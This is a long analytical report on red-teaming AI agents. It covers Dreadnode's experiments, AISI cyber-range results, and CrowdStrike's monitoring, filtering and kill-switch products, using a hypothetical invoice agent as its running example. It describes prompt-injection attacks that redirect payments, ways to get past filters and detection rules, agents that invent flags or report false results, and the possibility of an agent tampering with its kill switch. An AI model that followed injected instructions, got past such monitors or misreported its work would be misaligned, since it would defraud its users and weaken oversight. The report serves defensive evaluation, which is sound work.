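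An adaptive test such as ATLAS imitates a real attacker better than a fixed list of prompts. But each attempt in an adaptive test depends on earlier ones, so the firm cannot simply put the results into the formula. The rate also depends on both the attacking software and the agent, so a better attacker would get a higher rate from the same agent.

### Ranking the faults

Dheekonda and colleagues rank successful attacks by goal type and score. An attack that misuses a tool is critical if it scores at least 0.9, one level lower if it scores at least 0.7, and medium if it scores at least 0.5. The score measures how fully the attack achieved its goal, not how much damage it did, so a wrong payment of $20 and one of $4,900 could both be critical.

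Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, argues that a plain success-or-failure result doesn't show how harmful the action was, which is what a defender most needs to know. The paper uses a seven-level scale based on whether the action was reversible, whether it affected another party and whether it gave the agent more privileges. This scale is a better basis for the invoice firm's ranking, since a completed payment to a stranger is much harder to reverse than a false entry in the supplier list. The firm would still have to consider how often each attack works.

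Duplicates can also distort the ranking. OffSec notes that a testing agent can do well on a simple count by reporting the same fault nine ways. The firm could avoid this by grouping attacks by the repair they require.

### What the OWASP and NIST labels prove

Dreadnode matches its findings to standards that include the OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications. This Top 10 is a list of risks, so matching a fault to an entry is fairly easy. For example, an emailed invoice that triggers a wrong payment is prompt injection (LLM01) and probably also excessive agency (LLM06), which covers systems with more power than their task needs. In OWASP's separate list for agents, the same fault would come under goal hijacking (ASI01) and tool misuse (ASI02).

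The NIST AI Risk Management Framework describes what organizations should do, under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. The example finding in Dreadnode's tutorial is labeled "MEASURE MS-2.7", which concerns evaluating a system's security and resilience. The label shows that someone evaluated these, whether the system did well or badly. It doesn't cover other parts of the framework, such as who in the company is responsible for the risk.

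According to Dreadnode's *Compliance*, the software gives every finding from a given type of attack the same preset labels, so a label is not a separate judgment about the individual case. Auditors should also check which edition of a list the labels refer to, because ASI04 means supply-chain risk in Dreadnode's overview but insecure data handling in its compliance guide.

The platform also shows what percentage of each framework's categories a test covered. The OWASP list for language-model applications has ten categories, but in Dreadnode's example, testing one of them counts as 17%, or one-sixth. The software probably maps findings to only six of the categories, the number Dheekonda and colleagues give. If so, a test with 100% coverage could still leave out four of OWASP's risks, including misinformation and the poisoning of training data.

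A category can count as covered even if the test barely explored it or the agent failed every attempt. The labels help an auditor see what a company tested and what it left out, but the auditor has to look at the attempts to learn how the agent performed.

### Fixing the faults and testing again

The people fixing the agent receive the successful attack emails and the tool calls that followed. Strands Agents advises them to read the log first and confirm that each reported success is real. After that, the easiest mistake is to block the wording of one email without fixing the underlying weakness. Dreadnode suggests using successful attacks as training data rather than patching a single prompt. This should cover more variations, but it makes the right behavior likely rather than certain.

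For the invoice firm, the most reliable repair is the guardrail on the payment tool described earlier, provided that a manager, not the agent, controls the supplier list. A stranger's email could then redirect money to a new account only if the sender also deceived the manager or found a bug in the tool. The firm can check much of this repair with ordinary software tests.

The obvious way to test again is to repeat the attacks that worked. Dreadnode stores each test's script so that users can do this, and Strands Agents' *Red teaming* recommends keeping successful attacks for the same purpose. Repeating an attack gives strong evidence about whether that one email still works. If it used to work 30% of the time and still did, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be less than 1 in 1,000.

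Repeating the test gives little information about new emails, so the firm also needs to run a new search. Rare faults are hard to rule out even then. If attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time before the repair and the repair changed nothing, 200 new independent attempts would still all fail about 37% of the time.

The firm should also send the agent ordinary invoices, including some from new suppliers, because an agent that paid nobody would pass every attack test. The results apply only to the version tested. A new model, an extra tool or a changed MCP server can create a fault, so the firm has to retest the agent after each change.

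## What Dreadnode's own experiments found

Dreadnode has published several experiments on how well people and software can attack AI systems. Its own employees designed and ran the experiments and wrote up the results, in which the company has a commercial interest. The papers are still more useful than Dreadnode's marketing because they give enough detail for a reader to check some of the arithmetic, which is not always correct.

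### Scripts and people on Crucible

The largest study, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), covers 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges on Crucible, the company's practice site, between February 2024 and March 2025. Every target was an application built on a language model. Some were meant to keep a text secret, and others were connected to a database that the attacker was supposed to misuse. Users could type messages into a web chat or write a program to send them. Crucible logged every message and confirmed each success with a signed token, so there is little doubt about which attempts worked.

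Only 4,214 attempts succeeded, or 1.97%, and 41% of users never solved a challenge. The hardest challenge alone took up a quarter of all attempts. The study's main comparison therefore counts a user's whole effort on one challenge as one unit, however many messages it took. By that measure, users solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried. The rate was 69.5% when they used automation and 47.6% when they worked only by hand.

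The automated group contains only 347 of these user-challenge pairs, about 5% of the roughly 6,600 in the data. Users succeeded in 76.9% of the 160 pairs where they relied on automation alone and in 63.1% of the 187 where they combined automated and manual sessions. The combination did worse than automation alone, although Mulla and colleagues suggest that combining human creativity with automated search may be the best approach. Perhaps many users in the mixed group wrote a script only after failing by hand, which would leave that group with the harder cases.

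### Telling a script from a person

The researchers had to infer from the logs whether a person or a program had sent the messages. They divided each user's messages into sessions, starting a new one after any pause of more than five minutes. They classified a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 messages, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer. They also labeled 159 sessions themselves.

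They used these labels to train a classifier, which relied mainly on the number of messages, the variety of internet addresses and the regularity of the timing. They then sent the sessions that looked automated to two language models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, which also received the text of the messages. The researchers counted a session as automated if either model judged it to be, and found 868 automated sessions out of 19,823.

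Some of these numbers are inconsistent. GPT-4o alone flagged 881 sessions, so counting every session flagged by either model should have given at least 881, not 868. The paper also gives an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session, which would mean about 410,000 attempts in total, nearly twice the number in the whole dataset. If the paper's average of 8 attempts per manual session is right, the automated sessions averaged only about 72. These errors may not affect the success rates, but the labels are clearly approximate. Mulla and colleagues think they probably classed some manual sessions as automated.

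A more serious problem is that the labels partly measure persistence. Someone who sends three messages and gives up counts as a manual failure, while someone who sends 1,500 counts as automated. The median user made 18 attempts, so the manual group must include many casual visitors.

### Why the gap may not be due to automation

Users also chose their own method. Writing a script takes skill and time, so the people who wrote one may have been better at these challenges anyway.

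This difference in users alone could produce the whole gap in success rates. Suppose that, with or without automation, committed users solve 70% of challenges and casual users solve 45%. If committed users account for all the automated efforts but only a tenth of the manual ones, the automated group will solve 70% and the manual group 47.5%, almost the same rates as in the study.

The choice of challenge probably biases the overall comparison the other way. As Mulla and colleagues point out, people have little reason to automate a challenge they can solve by hand in a few minutes. They therefore tend to automate harder challenges, which should lower automation's success rate. Comparing the two groups on the same challenge avoids this problem, and automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30. However, many of these comparisons depend on a handful of people. On the "turtle" challenge,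 the success rate was 75% with automation and 8% without, but only about four users had automated it.

The study didn't randomly assign users to write a script or type by hand, so it shows only that people who automated succeeded more often. Automation could have helped by continuing after most people would have given up. On one challenge, where a chatbot guarded a table in a database, an automated session got the contents out on its 614th message. But a user working by hand solved a different challenge in 12 messages by disguising the request as a word game.

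Successful manual attempts took a median of 1.5 minutes, against 11.6 minutes for automated ones. The paper's reported figure is 5.2 times faster, but its medians give a ratio of 7.7. Neither ratio shows that people are faster at the same task, because scripts are rarely used on the easy challenges that people solve in a minute.

The timing method also distorts the results. The paper measured time from a user's first message to the successful one, including breaks, so a user who came back and solved a challenge a month later was recorded as taking a month. On one challenge, it gives 3.9 minutes for manual solutions and 25.8 minutes for automated ones, apparently as medians. The averages are 321 hours for manual solutions and 0.6 hours for automated ones, because a few users with long breaks raised the manual average enough to reverse the result.

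### Models attacking other AI systems

Two months later, Dreadnode published *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 language models as attackers on 70 Crucible challenges. These also included attacks on image, audio and data models. Each language model received the same description and starter code as a human player. It could write and run Python programs on a computer with internet access but could not see how the target worked.

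A run lasted up to 100 steps, and the model could not give up early. Most models had ten runs at each challenge, but GPT-4.5 had about five because OpenAI withdrew it during the study. To solve a challenge, the model had to obtain the hidden flag and submit it to Crucible, which checked it automatically, so the results did not depend on a judge model's opinion.

| Attacking model | Challenges solved at least once (of 70) | Share of all runs solved |
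|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 | 34.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 34 | 36.9% |
| o3-mini | 33 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 29 | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 20.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22 | 15.1% |
| Llama 4 17B | 7 | 1.0% |
| Qwen 32B | 2 | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0.0% |

All of these models are now far behind the best, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 61% of the challenges at least once while succeeding in only 47% of its runs, so a single run would have missed some faults it was able to find.

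The models did better at prompt injection than at most other kinds of attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 62% of prompt injection runs, compared with 32% for model inversion (recovering training data) and 26% for breaking into the system around a model. None of the six strongest models fooled an audio model. All six copied another model in at least 90% of runs, though the benchmark has only one challenge of that kind. Dreadnode's founders had earlier done the same to Proofpoint's email filter. Across all 12 models, the success rate was 31.7% on easy challenges and 1.8% on hard ones.

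Some low scores had little to do with attacking skill. To run a program, a model had to put the code between two tags in an exact format, and Qwen 32B made a syntax error in 99.6% of its runs. That it solved only two challenges is weak evidence of what it knew about attacks. High scores may be inflated, because almost all the challenges are public and some models could have trained on published solutions.

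The models also submitted 73,182 wrong flags, many of them invented and more than 800 from a single run. Crucible rejected them. A company that tests its own agent has no flags, so it would need to build an equivalent check, such as the account-number comparison described earlier for the invoice agent. Otherwise someone would have to sort the real successes from the invented ones.

Dawson and colleagues write that models were over 5,000 times faster than people on hard challenges. This ratio is not a credible comparison of working time. The average human time for "turtle" was 1,296.5 hours, or 54 days without sleep, so it almost certainly includes the long breaks described above. The models' times also cover only successful runs, and the three models that solved "turtle" each did so in just one run out of ten. Models were probably still much faster than people when they succeeded, since most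 of their successful runs took only minutes.

### Grading how an agent behaves

*PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can grade a hacking agent's conduct against written requirements. A flag proves that an attacker reached the goal, but a client who pays for a penetration test also cares how the attacker got there, because an agent could take over the right computer and crash three others on the way.

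They arranged the requirements as a tree. A broad requirement, such as respecting the agreed limits of the test, splits into narrower ones until each is a statement a judge can mark true (1) or false (0), for example that the agent left a particular computer alone. Weighted averages of these marks give the scores for the broader requirements.

The tested agent used GPT-4.1 and had to gain administrator control of part of a practice network of five Windows computers, which was deliberately built with many common weaknesses. The experiment used three of its runs, which averaged 138 tool calls each. Some judge models could not process such a long log at once, so the researchers gave them tools for searching it and saving notes. Thirteen models graded each run five times. Experienced penetration testers graded the same runs, and the researchers treated the testers' verdicts as correct.

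The measure of agreement was the F1 score. For a single kind of verdict, such as "requirement met", it combines precision *P*, the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that the experts also gave, with recall *R*, the share of the experts' verdicts of that kind that the judge also gave:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement. The best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.83 and gave the same verdict as the experts 85% of the time. GPT-4.1 and the freely available Kimi K2 both scored 0.79, while random verdicts scored 0.49. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $9 per run and Kimi K2 about $2. A human expert would cost about $94, based on the paper's cost comparison.

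At 85% agreement, about one verdict in seven was wrong, and some kinds of requirement were much harder to judge than others. On operational security, which mostly concerns whether the agent worked discreetly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 0.50, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.88. Caldwell and colleagues suggest using different models for different kinds of requirement. A majority vote among several copies of one model would help little, because each model gave nearly the same verdicts every time.

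Several of the freely available judge models made an error that would particularly worry a client. In some runs, the agent attacked a user account that the rules put off limits. These judges looked at a handful of the tool calls, did not find the account and marked the rule as obeyed. The strongest judges searched the whole log for the account's name, which ordinary software could also do.

Other errors came from loosely worded requirements. A rule against guessing passwords by brute force led some judges to penalize the agent for cracking stolen password hashes, a different technique that experts did not consider a violation. Adding more detail to the requirements improved the scores, but a company would have to add that detail before it knew which rules the judge would misread.

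The experiment covers only three runs of one agent on one network. The experts never disagreed with one another, which is surprisingly good for human graders and may be partly because they had helped write the requirements. People who hadn't helped might have interpreted some requirements differently, and then no judge could have matched everyone.

### An agent that runs the whole test

Dreadnode's most substantial experiment of 2026 is the case study in Dheekonda and colleagues' May paper on the company's red-teaming agent. The agent was given 68 goals, each to get harmful or biased content out of Meta's Llama Scout. In about three hours it carried out 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 attempts, and its human operator wrote no code.

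The paper reports an attack success rate of 85%, but its own results table supports a much lower figure. Of the 674 attacks, 401 ended in a full jailbreak, 20 in partial compliance and 253 in a refusal. The 85% counts all 573 "findings", including 152 of low severity. Only 421 attacks got even partial compliance, so those 152 must be attacks the table lists as refusals. Counting only full jailbreaks, the success rate is 59.5%. Measured by attempt, it is about 5%.

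Even the stricter rate depends on a judge model, Kimi K2, which also wrote the attacks. The case study does not compare Kimi K2's verdicts with those of human reviewers. Llama Scout was also not a hard target. It was at least 11 months old, since AIRTBench had already used it as an attacker under the name Llama 4 17B. The attacks achieved many of their goals without any disguise such as translation or role play.

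The experiment shows that an agent can assemble and run a large test with little human effort. It is weaker evidence for the paper's claim that weeks of work shrink to hours, because no human team ran the same test. Dheekonda and colleagues expect a comprehensive assessment to take days. Llama Scout also had no tools to misuse in this test, so the results are little evidence of whether the software would find a fault like the invoice agent's.

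Dreadnode has also been working on training better attackers in the artificial company networks that its platform generates. Dreadnode's *Manifests* describes each network as a graph of computers, user accounts, groups and login credentials, with links showing how they relate. The platform samples attack paths through each network, according to Dreadnode's *Worlds*. An attacker might, for example, use one stolen password to reach a computer that holds another password.

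Dreadnode's *Training integration* describes three ways customers can use this data to train a model. The model can imitate complete examples of attacks, learn from individual steps that carry a reward, or practice in a generated network and receive rewards as it goes. Such practice is cheap and harms nobody. Because these are instructions for customers rather than an experiment, it is unclear how much the training improves a model or whether the skill carries over to real networks.

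### Faults that nobody planted

On Crucible and the practice network, the researchers knew a weakness existed because someone had put it there, so they could measure how often an attacker missed one. A company's agent may have no serious fault, or one that nobody has thought of, so when an automated test finds nothing, the agent may be safe or the attacker may be too weak to find the fault.

A test that finds no faults can still leave a substantial risk. As a rough example, suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its agent has a serious fault, and its testing software finds 61% of such faults, the share of AIRTBench challenges that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved. If the test finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to 0.5 × 0.39 / (0.5 × 0.39 + 0.5), or about 28%. Real faults may also be harder to find than those in practice challenges, which would make the remaining risk higher.

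Searches that find nothing also tend to be expensive. In AIRTBench, failed runs used nearly six times as much text as successful ones, because the model kept trying until it reached the step limit. The experiments offer little guidance on when a company should stop searching. None of them tested an agent that a company was using, or measured whether such an agent became safer after repairs.

A government test from December 2026 comes closer to the problem of unknown faults, although it involves an ordinary computer network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network's design went through a security review and that its builders planted no route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models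 broke in on every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. With only 12 runs, the true success rate could be as low as 78% at 95% confidence, which would still be very high for a network without a planted weakness.

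Progress was fast in 2026. In April, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simpler 32-step network attack, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and its builders had planned a route in.

The Zero Energy result has important limits. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so members of the public could not simply repeat the attack with the released version. No security staff were watching the network, and Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The network as designed may therefore be harder to break into than the one the model attacked. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still responded to the result by urging organizations to reassess their defenses, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened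 cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy on every completed run, but it was less successful in tests on real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside evaluation in which models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

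These results matter more for CrowdStrike's attacking model Red Tempest than for tests of customers' AI agents, which require different skills. But in both cases, a target can appear secure only because the attacking model is too weak. Anyone who had tested Zero Energy only with GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen every attack fail and might have concluded that the network was secure. A company could make the same mistake when Dreadnode's software finds no weaknesses, so it should repeat the test when stronger attacking models become available.

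## How testing fits with monitoring and the kill switch

Testing misses some faults, so a company also needs to watch its agents while they work and be able to stop them. CrowdStrike plans to cover an agent's whole life cycle with Falcon Guardian, which it launched in September 2026, and the technology it is buying from Dreadnode and Fiddler. Only some of this technology was part of Falcon in early December. Dreadnode and Fiddler already sell their own software, so a customer could buy all the pieces but would have to connect them itself.

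| Job | Product | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find and list agents | Falcon Guardian | Available for Windows and Mac computers, with wider cloud coverage to come |
| Attack the agent before release | Dreadnode's platform | Not yet part of Falcon |
| Check its ordinary work before release | Fiddler, as Falcon Observe | Not yet part of Falcon |
| Filter what goes in and out | Falcon Guardian | Available for some agents |
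| Spot unusual behavior | Agent Insider Threat Detection | Announced |
| Stop the agent | AI Kill Switch | Available for cutting off models, with other controls to come |
| Explain what happened | Falcon Guardian and Falcon Observe | Guardian's part available, Observe announced |

### Finding the agent

A company can't test an agent it doesn't know about. Suppose the invoice agent began as an experiment on a laptop in the accounts department. Guardian would look for it with the Falcon sensor, a program that CrowdStrike's customers already run on their computers. CrowdStrike (2026) said when it launched Guardian that the list of agents it finds would include running and dormant ones and show who deployed each one.

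CrowdStrike's favorite example is a large customer that had approved 300 agents and found 18,000. CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, opened his September keynote with these figures, according to *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026). The total depends on what counts as an agent. If 6,000 programmers each had three coding assistants, those would account for all 18,000, and none of them would make payments. Still, no company could test that many agents thoroughly. A list of its agents would help a company first test the ones that can spend money or read sensitive data.

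Guardian can also block types of agent that the company has not approved. This was the main feature it added over its predecessor, Falcon AI Detection and Response, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026).

The list has gaps. In a September blog post, CrowdStrike (2026) included Linux among the systems where Guardian could find agents, but on its later product page it describes discovery on Linux and cloud workloads as "coming soon". Companies often run finished software on Linux servers in the cloud. The invoice agent might therefore appear on the list while it is an experiment on a laptop, then disappear when the firm moves it to a cloud server and starts to rely on it.

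### Two kinds of test before release

Dreadnode would then attack the agent, as described earlier. Fiddler also evaluates agents before release, but mainly to check whether they do their ordinary work properly. Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's announcement, which lists accuracy, task completion and policy compliance as things Fiddler evaluates. For the invoice agent, such a test might replay several hundred old invoices and check that the agent pays the right amounts, asks for approval above $5,000 and finishes the payments it reports as done.

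The two companies' work overlaps. Deutscher writes that Fiddler's software also looks for security problems before launch, including malicious AI-generated code and leaks of training data. It can try different combinations of models and settings to find the least risky one.

A change that improves an agent's results on old invoices can worsen its results against attacks. Honest suppliers sometimes write that they have changed banks, so an agent that readily acts on such emails may do well on old invoices but will also be easier to defraud. If the firm uses Fiddler to choose a new model or new settings, it should run Dreadnode's attacks again on that version. A shared platform could make this routine, which is probably the best argument for owning both companies.

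Otto reports that CrowdStrike expects both products to be generally available by the end of January 2027, the same quarter in which it expects the deals to close. That leaves little time to combine them with Falcon, so the first versions may be close to what the startups already sell.

### Filtering what the agent reads and writes

Once the agent is at work, the job is runtime protection, which means detecting and stopping harmful actions as they happen. Guardian can inspect an agent's activity in several places. It can check messages and actions at hooks, which are points where the agent's own software pauses for the check. The Falcon sensor watches the programs and files the agent uses on a computer, and its network traffic. A gateway, which is a server between agents and the models they use, can check everything that passes through it.

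CrowdStrike names five agents that work with its hooks, all mainly for writing software: Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenCode and Cursor. A firm that built its own invoice agent would probably have to rely on the gateway, which was still at an early test stage in September. CrowdStrike had released it by 3 November and includes it with Guardian at no extra charge, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026).

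The gateway is a sensible place to look for prompt injection. When the invoice agent opens an email, the text goes to the model through the gateway, and the model's next tool call comes back the same way. The gateway could block either one. But it does not directly monitor what the payment tool then does, so the firm still needs the tool's own records.

Fiddler's own filters, a set of models called Centor, block malicious prompts and harmful output. Fiddler claims that Centor adds less than 80 milliseconds to each request. If an agent calls its model ten times to process an invoice, and Centor checks both the input and the output each time, the delay could reach 1.6 seconds. Nobody would notice this in a batch of invoices, but it would be annoying in a spoken conversation. The 80-millisecond figure also doesn't measure how many attacks Centor catches.

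CrowdStrike already had a similar filter from Pangea, a company it agreed to buy in 2025. Enterprise AI World's *CrowdStrike to Acquire Pangea to Secure Enterprise AI Development and Usage* reproduces a passage advertising "up to 99% efficacy" and a delay of less than 30 milliseconds. "Up to" means that 99% is a best case, and an attacker who adapts to the filter will not send the emails it handles best.

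Guardian now also uses SafeMind models to detect attacks. Centor's future is unclear, because CrowdStrike (2026) describes Falcon Observe as a product for evaluating, monitoring and explaining agents and does not mention filters. CrowdStrike may move Centor into Guardian or retire it.

### Noticing unusual behavior

Agent Insider Threat Detection is meant to detect unusual behavior rather than the bad text that filters look for. It will learn how each agent and the person responsible for it normally behave, then flag departures from that pattern even if the agent has broken no rule. It will run in Falcon Next-Gen SIEM, CrowdStrike's system for collecting and searching security records. CrowdStrike announced the feature on 4 November, but its product page still listed it as "coming soon" later that month.

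This should help with the fraudulent $3,000 invoice, since the agent would be paying an account it had never paid before. But a first payment to an honest supplier looks the same. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 payments a month, 20 of them to new accounts, and one of those 20 is a fraud. An alert for every new account would flag the fraud and 19 honest payments. A small firm could check all 20 by phone, but a company with 18,000 such agents would get 360,000 alerts a month.

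CrowdStrike has its own AI agents investigate the alerts. They could quickly dismiss an alert about a payment that matches a signed contract, for example. But they may also have to read the attacker's email, which would give the attacker a chance to mislead them too.

If criminals are already stealing from the firm when the software starts learning what is normal, their payments become part of that normal pattern. A clean attack test beforehand would reduce this risk but not remove it.

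### Reconstructing what the agent did

Fiddler's main field is observability, which means recording an agent's steps so that people can reconstruct what it did and why. Reconstructing this is harder when several agents share the work. Suppose one agent reads the invoices, a second compares them with the supplier list and a third makes the payments. After a theft, the third agent's log shows only a normal request from the second.

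A trace links each step to the one that led to it. An investigator could start from the payment, find the request from the second agent and follow it back to the attacker's email. Otto says Fiddler's software produces these traces across systems of agents and works with common tools for building them, including LangGraph, Amazon Bedrock and Google ADK. Deutscher adds that developers can use it to find the step that went wrong.

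Fiddler also flags drift, a gradual change in an agent's behavior. For example, the invoice agent might send 8% of invoices to a manager in June and 2% in September. The suppliers may be charging less, or an update to the model may be causing the agent to miss invoices it should send. Someone at the firm has to find the cause.

Another function is to flag invented answers. Some are easy to catch with a good trace. If the agent reports that it paid a supplier but the trace contains no payment call, the report is false. An invented reason for a late payment is harder to catch because the records may contain nothing to compare it with.

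Kurtz calls Fiddler "the flight recorder for every agent" and promises that it will explain why an agent acted as it did. Its record of what an agent did is much more reliable than its explanation of why. A trace can include the reasoning that the model wrote before acting, but that reasoning is also model output and may leave out what actually influenced the model. A better check is to rerun the step many times with and without the suspected cause, such as a suspicious email that the agent read before making a wrong payment. If the agent makes the wrong payment in most runs with the email and in none without it, the email almost certainly caused the error.

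Guardian already does part of this job through its Agent Graph, which connects an agent's instructions with the tools it used and the effects on the company's computers. For customers who have the Agent Graph, Falcon Observe would mainly add tests of ordinary work and closer analysis of individual decisions.

### The AI Kill Switch

CrowdStrike released its AI Kill Switch on 3 November as part of Guardian. An authorized administrator triggers the switch, which does not delete the agent's code, and Guardian records the action for audits. Subin (2026), in *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*, reports that the software can detect an agent's activity, but a person must decide whether to cut the agent off and whether to restore its access later.

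The version on sale in November worked through a gateway, either CrowdStrike's own or another company's. When the administrator uses the switch, the gateway stops passing requests to the model. The invoice agent can then produce no new tool calls, so it soon stops. But if the model has already written a payment call, the software around it may still make the payment. An agent that reaches its model without going through the gateway would keep working, which is likely to be a common problem with agents the company never approved.

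CrowdStrike has described the switch inconsistently. In its overview of new releases, CrowdStrike (2026) writes that the switch uses the Falcon sensor to terminate agents and prevent them from running again. However, EconoTimes reported on launch day that the ability to end an agent on the computer where it runs was still in development, with no date. It also listed controls across cloud environments, user identities, online business software and browsers as in development. In its launch summary, CrowdStrike (2026) likewise promises control over access to models now and a "foundation" for coordinated containment. The narrower description is probably accurate for early December, since it separates finished features from planned ones.

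The switch's precision also matters. AJ Shipley, the product chief, told reporters that a person could use it with "surgical precision" or shut down all AI, according to Alspach. CrowdStrike's product page describes cutting off chosen models and providers, with stopping by type of agent still to come. If administrators can only cut off models and providers, stopping the invoice agent might also stop a customer service agent that uses the same model. An administrator who expects that disruption may hesitate, and the delay could let the invoice agent do more damage.

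Suppose a criminal has sent 40 fake invoices for $3,000 each and the agent pays one a minute. If the alert arrives after two minutes and the administrator needs another 15 to understand it and use the kill switch, about 17 payments have gone out, worth $51,000 in total. The switch saves the remaining $69,000 but doesn't recover the money already paid. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner quoted on Slashdot, calls it "an emergency brake, not a rewind button". She adds that its effectiveness depends on how quickly the company notices a problem and whether the attacker has also compromised the security software.

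Kurtz has argued that the switch is safe from interference because it sits outside the model, where an agent "can't argue with it, rewrite it, or wait it out". He is right that an agent can't persuade a gateway. But the gateway is ordinary software with settings and passwords, and the tests described earlier showed that the strongest models can break into a hardened network. An agent that administers the company's servers might be able to interfere with the switch, though an invoice agent with access to one mailbox and one payment tool is unlikely to.

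He also argues that companies will deploy more agents if they are certain they can stop them. This could leave a company worse off if it adds agents where the switch does not yet reach.

The switch affects one customer's access to a model, not the model itself, so it does not address the larger worry about AI systems that escape their developers' control. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, both members of Congress, have proposed a Kill Switch Act that would require AI companies to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their models. This would be difficult because powerful systems run on many computers and there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it.

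### From a test finding to a repair

CrowdStrike plans to have Guardian turn Dreadnode's findings into recommendations. Dreadnode can show that an email led an agent to misuse a tool, and Guardian has information about where else the customer uses that agent or tool. In principle, one finding could then lead to repairs in a dozen places. But neither Otto nor Deutscher gives an example of a recommendation, and someone still has to accept each one, change the system and test again.

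To see what the repairs might look like, suppose Dreadnode finds an email that, in 30% of attempts, gets the invoice agent to add a stranger's account to the supplier list and then pay it.

The firm's best response is to remove the agent's permission to edit the supplier list, as described earlier. The firm could do this in its own software. CrowdStrike also sells a product that gives each agent its own identity and limits which company resources it can reach, but this would help only if the product can let the agent read the list but not edit it.

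This means extra work for the manager, which some firms will not accept. Those firms could add a filter at the gateway for emails that ask the agent to change a supplier's details. If the filter stops 90% of such emails, and those it misses still work 30% of the time, the success rate falls from 30% to 3%. At that rate, as in the earlier example, an attacker who sends 50 emails will probably still get a payment. His chances would be better if he found a wording that gets past the filter and reused it. Firms could use Dreadnode's software to search for such wordings before an attacker finds them.

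The firm could ask for a detection rule that raises an alert whenever the agent adds an account and pays it within a day. The rule does not depend on the wording of the email, so rewriting the email does not help the attacker. An attacker who knew about the rule could get around it by waiting two days to send an invoice. The alert comes after the payment, so it is most useful if the bank holds transfers to new accounts long enough for someone to cancel them.

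The firm can also decide in advance when to stop the agent. For instance, two alerts within an hour could prompt a call to an administrator who has written permission to use the kill switch without consulting anyone. That might cut the 15 minutes in the earlier example to three, and the loss from $51,000 to about $15,000. The firm should practice this on a test copy. Otherwise, an administrator may discover only during a theft that the agent's traffic does not go through the gateway.

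For payments, pausing the agent before each risky action would be better than stopping it afterwards. CrowdStrike lists a feature that makes an agent wait for a person's approval when it calls a sensitive tool. But CrowdStrike presents this as a control for the agents security teams use in their own work, so the firm would probably have to build its own version into the payment tool.

Falcon Observe could help if the attacker had used the same trick before the test found it. The firm could search old traces for every time the agent changed the supplier list after reading an email, then check where the money went. This works only for the period when the firm was recording the agent, which is a good reason to start recording before the first test.

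## How much protection adversarial testing gives

A company that attacks its own agent may find a fault before a criminal does. It can repeat the attack after a fix to see whether the fix worked, and it can use successful attacks to train the model or a filter. Few published measurements compare the same agent before and after a fix, so it is hard to tell how much safer this testing makes an agent.

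### Before and after a fix

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) makes such a comparison for Spotlighting, a defense that marks the trusted parts of a model's input and tells the model to pay extra attention to them. The attacks were prompt injections that tampered with the user's task instead of ordering the agent to do something else. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No defense | With Spotlighting |
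|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 23.2% | 22.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.6% | 18.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17.4% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.1% | 8.1% |

Spotlighting helped Sonnet 4.5 somewhat but did not help Kimi K2.5. When there was no attack, all four models completed more of their tasks with spotlighting than without it.

Sonnet 4.5 without the Spotlighting defense resisted far more attacks than Sonnet 4 with it. Adversarial testing may explain some of the improvement, as Anthropic (2025) describes testing Sonnet 4 for agent safety before release. But a new model differs from the old one in many ways, so the improvement can't be traced to the testing.

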